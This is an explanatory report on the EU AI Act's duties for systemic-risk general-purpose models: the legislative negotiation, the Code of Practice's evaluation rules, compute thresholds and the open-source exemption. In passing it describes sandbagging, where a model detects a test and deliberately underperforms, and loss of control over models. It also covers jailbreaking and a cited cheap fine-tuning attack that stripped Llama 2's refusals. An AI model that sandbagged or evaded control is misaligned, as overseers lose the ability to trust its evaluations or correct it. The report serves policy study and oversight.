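# The EU AI Act's evaluation rules for systemic-risk models and its open-source exemption

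## How the AI Act came to single out the most capable models, 2023–2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as policing or credit scoring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, and places its heaviest duties on the providers of the most capable ones. Those providers must test for and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this top class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model is in the top class.

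### Three definitions and a unit

Article 3(63) of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. This is a broad category. The European Commission's late-2024 *General FAQ* cites a recital under which a model should normally count if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data.

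Article 3(65) defines systemic risk much more narrowly, as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, autonomous models that escape their developers' control, and disinformation at scale.

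The standard is therefore relative, and the class should move as the best models improve. A harm that any mid-range model could cause is hard to call systemic under this standard, however many people it hurts. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to this in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue that large-scale discrimination or manipulation can come from many kinds of model, and that research on systemic risk in finance focuses more on how failures spread between institutions than on how powerful any one of them is. This is a strong criticism of the label, but the drafters had the narrower aim of addressing new dangers that appear first in the strongest models.

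Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

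### The negotiation

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. That works for software that screens job applicants, but badly for a model whose developer cannot list its uses. During the final talks, Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told The Independent that regulating "foundation models", as such models were then called, went "against the logic of the entire law". Yet without rules, she said, nobody further up the supply chain would be accountable to the companies building on these models.

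The EU's two law-making bodies disagreed about how to regulate general-purpose AI. The Council, where the national governments sit, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note to the governments' ambassadors, compares the two positions. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, with the Commission adding the details later. Parliament wanted requirements on the foundation model itself, before anyone built it into a product, and wrote them directly into its version of the law as a new Article 28b.

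Parliament's rules for foundation models alarmed open-source developers. On 26 July 2023, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a joint appeal, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Open Future's text of the same title (2023), published that day, explained that the rules had prompted the appeal. The signatories counted several hundred openly available models that already fitted the definition of a foundation model. Many came from groups with nothing like a compliance department. EleutherAI had trained more than two dozen language models on donated computing time, and the BigScience project had brought together over 1,200 researchers to work on a single multilingual model, trained on a French public supercomputer.

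The appeal made five requests:

- a clear definition of AI components;
- confirmation that developing open-source components together, and posting them in public repositories, does not by itself bring a developer under the Act;
- a role for the open-source community in the work of the planned AI Office;
- a research exception that allows limited testing in real conditions;
- requirements for foundation models in proportion to how people develop and use them.

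The signatories feared that open-source projects would face rules written for companies selling products. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* expresses the worry that the Act would treat upstream projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". The signatories did not ask for a blanket exemption, and they conceded that openness alone would not guarantee good outcomes.

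By October the negotiators were making progress on a tiered scheme, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, Italy, France and Germany rejected any two-tier approach in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Their position would have left no special class of models to test. They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI and that the Act should regulate those. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Every developer would publish a model card, a short document describing a model's capabilities, limits and test results, and a governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Penalties could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the code and an impact assessment supported penalties.

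The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies and thought it could sink the whole Act. The French start-up Mistral led a push to exempt foundation models entirely, according to *EU 'final' talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, a TechCrunch report reposted by AIPressRoom. Google and Microsoft had opposed rules on general-purpose AI earlier in the year, according to findings by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, described in Time. Lobbyists had argued, the group found, that such models become dangerous only when someone, often a smaller company, applies them to a high-risk use. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe likewise asked negotiators to regulate high-risk applications and not the underlying technology.

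Critics answered that this would put the burden on the companies least able to carry it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Time that developers shape a model during its development and calibration, and that an exemption would spare them scrutiny of something "core to their business model". The critics seem to have the stronger argument on testing, because a small firm that rents access to a model can check its own product but cannot see how the developer trained the model or change what the model can do.

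The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The Council's presidency sent governments a draft on 28 November. Unlike the final law, this draft set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, automatically put a model in the top class if 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it, and required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

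Negotiators reached the deal between 6 and 8 December. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), quoting the news site Euractiv, noted that a leaked compromise text already contained both the lower threshold and the open-source exemption. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) records that the final text set the threshold at 10^25, above Parliament's opening figure and below the Council's 10^26. The number of users became one factor among several, and the duty to evaluate moved from the general list to the one for systemic-risk models.

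That last change made the threshold more important. In the November draft, it determined which providers had extra duties on top of evaluation, but in the adopted law it largely determines whether a provider has a duty to evaluate at all. The law also kept the three governments' favoured instrument, a code of practice, but in a different role. Providers can choose to use it to show that they comply with binding duties.

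### The rules that came out of it

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model below that threshold can still qualify, without a Commission decision, if benchmarks and other tests show that it matches the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and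 the numbers of business and individual users.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks can start before training ends because, according to Recital 112, developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

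Membership brings four duties under Article 55(1). The provider must:

1. evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model do harm;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
3. track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
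4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The November draft had used the same words about protocols and tools for all providers, and the final text added adversarial testing. Neither version specifies how many tests to run, what counts as a pass or which dangers to test for. The legislators left those details to the code of practice.

The open-source exemption relieves providers of some of the ordinary duties. To qualify under Article 53(2), a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54(6) also exempts open-source providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it.

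| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
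| The four duties of Article 55(1) | No | No | Yes |

The right-hand column applies to developers of the largest open models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* states that they "are not exempt from any of their obligations". The Commission's FAQ explains that publishing an advanced model may bring large benefits, including for safety research, but anyone who downloads it can more easily remove its safeguards, and the provider has fewer ways to act after release. The FAQ concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate the risks before release. The six signatories of the 2023 appeal thus got much of the proportionality they had wanted for small projects, while the legislators treated openness in the most capable models as a reason to test earlier.

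### Why compute, and why 10^25

A law that requires tests for dangerous models needs a way to identify those models before anyone has tested them. If test results alone decided who had to test, a provider could avoid the requirement by not testing. Training compute avoids this problem because developers can estimate it before training begins and calculate it before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check it without learning trade secrets.

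Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case at the time for using training compute to single out models. They argue that more compute predictably lowers a model's error on its training task, that lower error tends to bring broader capabilities, and that more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail while many people rely on them. The connection weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter that triggers notification and evaluation, and that the evaluation results should then guide the choice of safeguards. The Act mostly follows this pattern. Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement it.

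The Act's recital counts the computation used for the main training run, for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main run. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was based on the main run, and that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. They also thought it impractical to re-measure a model each time someone fine-tuned it. But they acknowledged that such later work could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which is a fair reason for a legislator to count it.

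The case for setting the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations was weaker. The Commission told journalists in December 2023 that the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a TechCrunch report reposted on techcom.pages.dev. The Commission added that the legislators had not discussed whether the figure would cover GPT-4 or Gemini, then the leading models of OpenAI and Google. A year later, it estimated in its FAQ that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were developing such models. This supports using 10^25 to identify the richest developers, but does not show that danger begins there. Heim and Koessler found high uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute. The number was a compromise between two negotiating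 positions, and Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had set a threshold ten times the EU's, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the gap amounted to roughly 20 months of growth. The order required American developers to notify the government, describe how they secured their model weights and share their red-teaming results. The EU's rules go further by requiring providers to evaluate their models and mitigate the risks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

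## Writing the evaluation rules into the Code of Practice, 2024–2025

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the testing details that Article 55 leaves open for providers of systemic-risk models. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, chose thirteen outside experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. The nine people who led those three groups wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

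The groups began work in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), a Council of Europe body that follows media law. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second.

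The chairs held separate workshops for the companies facing regulation, which gave those companies an additional way to influence the text. These workshops began on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft to discuss. The second and third drafts list them but no meetings specifically for civil society. The European Commission announced only in March 2025 that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on the models. Drafters had good reason to consult the people who would have to run the tests, but most other participants were limited to surveys and large group meetings. The chairs had no financial interests in the industry, however, and in the second draft they explained their main changes and the objections behind them.

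### Who does the testing

Providers and their critics disagreed most about whether a company could rely on its own tests. In November 2024, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators, but did not define "sufficient". The drafters asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how the Code should account for the immaturity of the testing industry.

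Providers objected that there were still few qualified evaluators, that outside testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a form of pre-approval in practice. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published five weeks later, narrowed the duty to cases where a provider lacked expertise or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market. The drafters responded to the concern about pre-approval by saying that providers would submit the external results only at release and could disagree with them. The draft was a large concession to providers, since each would largely judge for itself whether its model needed outside testing.

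The third draft, of March 2025, made outside assessment the default again. Technology trade bodies responded that "serious issues remain", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and described the external assessments as burdensome. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued for outside assessment because evaluators have wide discretion over their methods, so a company that tests its own model both sets the test and judges the result. EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices and machinery, and yearly external scrutiny of the largest online platforms. The paper also noted that start-ups building on a large model have too little bargaining power to demand such checks from its provider. It would have allowed an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

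The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, published on 10 July 2025) requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own staff, but keeps two exceptions.

| Version | Outside testing before release | When a provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Left open for comment |
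| December 2024 | Only for some risks | No added risk and enough in-house expertise, or a good-faith search fails |
| March 2025 | Independent external assessments, including evaluations | The model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
| July 2025 | Independent external evaluations | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or an early search fails |

The final text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search, the same four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed. A provider that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception addresses the providers' best argument, the shortage of evaluators, and should matter less as more evaluators enter the market. Independence means no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The provider still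 chooses its evaluators, and the definition does not expressly forbid paying them.

Another complaint was that the drafters had gone beyond the law. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act". This is literally true of outside testing, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who should do it. The drafters relied on their reading of Recital 114, which explains the article. The Code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign can show compliance in another way. But Freshfields expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets the Act for everyone, so companies had reason to contest its wording.

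### Which dangers to test for

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In December the drafters folded automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. They kept illegal discrimination but confined it to harm from a model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse. The final text specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

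- CBRN: the model makes it significantly easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

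Discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected that the third draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft" and that the draft covered a narrower range of risks, but it welcomed the change that made it harder for providers to avoid outside assessment.

The final text still covers fundamental rights, but in a weaker form. When signatories look for further risks, they must consider examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and sexual abuse material. But discrimination will often fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, because weaker models discriminate too. The drafters had to follow that definition, but it did not force them to remove large-scale discrimination, which they had treated as systemic in two drafts under the same law. In December they said they were selecting risks partly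 by whether providers could assess them and whether anyone had already done so. Those criteria favour risks that the leading companies were already testing for, and the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices.

The institute also thought the drafters had reduced whistleblower protections. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but acknowledged limits in whistleblowers' legal protection and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

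### From first tests to the Model Report

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it will judge and reduce risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. During development it runs lighter tests at points of its own choosing, for instance each time training compute reaches a certain level. Before release it must complete a full assessment:

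1. The provider identifies the risks. It always includes the four specified ones, adds any others it finds, and writes scenarios for how each harm could come about.
2. It evaluates the model under Measure 3.2. Suitable methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and human uplift studies, which can compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
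3. It compares the results with its risk tiers under Measure 4.1. For the four specified risks, these tiers must be measurable, describe capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and users can defeat safeguards.
4. It decides under Measure 4.2 whether to proceed. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model and adding safeguards, and then assess it again.
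5. It reports to the AI Office under Commitment 7, in a Model Report due by the time the model goes on the market.

The evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that providers accept as best. A provider therefore cannot defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors also use it.

The tiers are a weaker point because each provider sets its own. One provider might set a cyber tier at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If its model nearly manages this in testing, the provider should treat the tier as reached because of the safety margin. But another provider could set its tier higher and release a model with identical results. In the second draft, tiers were to be set on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, but the final text omits this. The AI Office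 can challenge a provider's justification, but the Code contains no common limit for it to apply.

In the Model Report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It also supplies the results of relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. These samples can help the AI Office tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a software bug or a refusal to answer. The provider must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Providers do not need the AI Office to approve the report before release, a requirement they had feared.

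### What counts as a good evaluation

Appendix 3 sets three scientific standards for the evaluations. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test. Evaluators can support it by using large samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, so evaluators should document how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

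An evaluation can meet all these standards and still understate what the model can do, so the appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full abilities. Evaluators might give the model more computing time, better prompts, software tools or further training. They must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group that could retrain the model, for example, asking it a few typed questions is not enough. Evaluators must also test the model as customers are likely to use it, including with the tools they will connect to it.

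When eliciting a model's capabilities, providers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test. The Code's example is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The Code does not prescribe a method for catching sandbagging, but it requires providers to use techniques that are at least state of the art.

The evaluators need suitable expertise, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate to design a test, run it and analyse the results. Evaluators can cite this figure if a provider offers them only a few days before a launch, although the Code presents it as an example.

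The second draft contained numerical targets. For the most serious risks, it suggested that the engineering hours spent on elicitation should average 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. It also proposed independent reproduction of half the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risk tier. The drafters dropped all such targets in March 2025 and strengthened the reporting duties. Hours are a poor measure of quality, but an outsider could have checked them more easily than whether a company's work was "adequate".

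### The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release small variations on a model they have already tested. Under Appendix 2, a provider can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin;
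- the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The provider still does its own assessment of the model but does not need outside evaluators for that risk. It also does not have to give independent researchers free access after release.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before 10 July 2025. The provider must know it well, which rules out most competitors' closed models, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it means an older model can serve as the reference without ever having passed the Code's tests. The rule also allows small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. A provider could in principle release a series of models, each compared only with the one before, and end up well above the original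 in capability. This is possible because the ban on material increases in risk applies to each step, and the appendix does not require a comparison with the first model.

### What the Code means for releasing weights

The Code applies the same standard of acceptable risk whether or not a provider will publish a model's weights, but publication makes the standard harder to meet. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and block abusive customers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters and privately fine-tune it (train it further) to undo its safeguards.

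The elicitation rule has a similar effect, because evaluators must fine-tune the model if its likely misusers can. A provider planning an open release therefore cannot rely on the official version's refusals, and has to show that the risks remain acceptable after a capable user has altered the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, another safeguard on the Code's list, may help more than refusals, because the downloaded model never learned that material.

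The Code also lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as a possible safeguard. A provider could sell access through its own servers for some months, watch for misuse and then publish the weights. The Code does not require this delay, but a provider unsure about its safeguards would struggle to justify skipping it.

The Code's duties to secure a model's weights end when the provider publishes the weights, since anyone can then download them. The duties also do not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one existing open-weight model, so each strong open release can relieve the owners of weaker closed models of these duties. The Code does not explain how to compare a model that is weaker overall but better at, say, cyberattacks. Treating such a model as "inferior" would defeat the purpose of the rule.

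The greatest difficulty is with Measure 4.2, which lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to unacceptable risk. Suppose that eight months after an open release, researchers discover an inexpensive way to make the model far better at designing pathogens. The provider can take down its download page, change the licence and publish a safer version, but it can't retrieve the copies already in circulation, and a criminal will ignore the new licence. The provider can still offer tools that help others defend themselves, which the Code lists as a safeguard.

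The drafters knew that open release posed special problems. In the first draft, they asked how providers could monitor open-weight models after release and respond to serious incidents. In the second, they proposed licences that would require users to share evidence of risks. The final text suggests looking for signs of misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums, although this monitoring cannot stop the misuse it finds.

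For open-weight models, the protection has to come before release. The text supports a strict approach. A provider must act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, and its safety margin must allow for later improvements in capability and for safeguards that users have "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Since a published model can stay in circulation indefinitely, its margin should be wider than that of a model the provider can switch off, though the drafters did not spell this out. The reporting timetable adds to the problem, because the AI Office may receive the Model Report only on the day of release. If the Office accepts that a provider is acting in good faith, it can receive an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later, when the weights could already have been available to download for three weeks.

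### Who signed

The final Code came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies among the first signatories (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025), while the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

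The list of signatories has since become shorter. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It no longer listed Accexible, which had appeared in an earlier version. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the evaluation procedure but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

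Meta announced before August 2025 that it would not sign the Code. As of September 2026 it still had not signed, and neither had the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. All three are known for publishing the weights of large models. They must still comply with the Act for any models it covers, and the European Commission requires non-signatories to demonstrate compliance in some other way. But they have not committed to the Code's rules on fine-tuning attacks, safety margins or outside evaluators.

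## Which models are covered: the compute threshold and the open-source exemption since July 2025

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final Code appeared, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to explain which models it thinks the Act covers. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission alone enforces these rules and will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

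Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. A model with only narrow skills does not count, however much compute went into it. The Commission's examples include a 10^24 FLOP model that only transcribes speech and another that only plays chess. The compute threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models.

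### Counting the compute

A provider must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main training run starts, then keep track of the total. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model from that run onwards as work on the same model, so later training adds to the total. If a provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

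Providers can leave out compute spent on evaluations, on failed experiments and on synthetic data that is publicly accessible. They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

The guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate, and a provider should aim to be accurate within 30%. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, at 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, this gives about 10^23 FLOP. The other uses the model's design:

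compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust that parameter.

The Commission offers this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. For these, the active parameters, meaning those used per token, give a better estimate of the operations performed, which the Act counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, according to its technical report. The formula puts it at about a third of the threshold using active parameters, but six times the threshold using total parameters.

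| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |

These estimates use the developers' published figures and cover only the main training. Z.ai could add about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to GLM-5 before the model reached the threshold.

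### When a modifier becomes a provider

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats someone who downloads and modifies a model as a provider with their own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

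A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model passes this mark takes on the testing duties for the new version. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. It admits that few modifications are this large today.

The rule protects the many small companies that fine-tune models for their own products. But compute is a poor measure of modifications meant to remove safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of that model's refusals with one graphics chip and less than $200. Doing the same to a current model would take far less than a third of its training compute, so the responsibility would stay with the original provider.

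### Which licences qualify

The open-source exemption depends on the licence, how the provider makes money and what the provider publishes. The guidelines explain which licence terms are acceptable.

| Licence term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Allowed |
| Users must share modified versions on similar terms | Allowed |
| No use in areas that pose a significant risk to safety, security or rights | Allowed if proportionate and non-discriminatory |
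| Research or non-commercial use only | Disqualifies |
| No redistribution | Disqualifies |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | Disqualifies |
| Separate commercial licence for specific uses | Disqualifies |

A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, or if it offers the model only on its own website and makes visitors pay or see advertisements. Requiring users' personal data in return for access generally counts as payment. The provider can still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the model itself remains free. It must publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations with the weights. Because it does not have to publish the training data, it must still have a copyright policy and summarise the data.

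Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore fail the licence test even if it were below the compute threshold. Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and DeepSeek did the same with its March 2025 update of V3. Unless their models qualify as systemic-risk models on other grounds, both companies are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative.

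The Act also gives Meta and DeepSeek until 2 August 2027 to comply, because they released their models before 2 August 2025. But Z.ai's remaining duties applied as soon as it placed GLM-5 on the EU market.

### How well compute tracks capability

Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a first filter partly because capability tests and risk estimates, which track danger more closely, are not available to regulators early in a model's development. They also argued that compute is fairly hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model.

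Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that barely add to its compute. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of a threshold, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look.

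Updating the compute threshold works best as a response to gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10^23 by December 2026. That change would be large but steady, so a regulator could adjust the threshold to match.

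Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is harder to deal with. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 (2025) compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. On problems from a US school mathematics competition, the model scored 47% after reinforcement learning alone and 73% after training on R1's outputs. Under the guidelines, the developer of the distilled model does not count the compute used to train R1, so a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while staying far below the threshold.

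Users can also increase a model's capability after training by using more compute on each question. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 model solved 74% of problems from the same competition with one attempt at each. It solved 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them. The training compute was the same in both cases. Tests with good elicitation can reveal this extra ability, but the Act requires them only for models already in the systemic-risk class.

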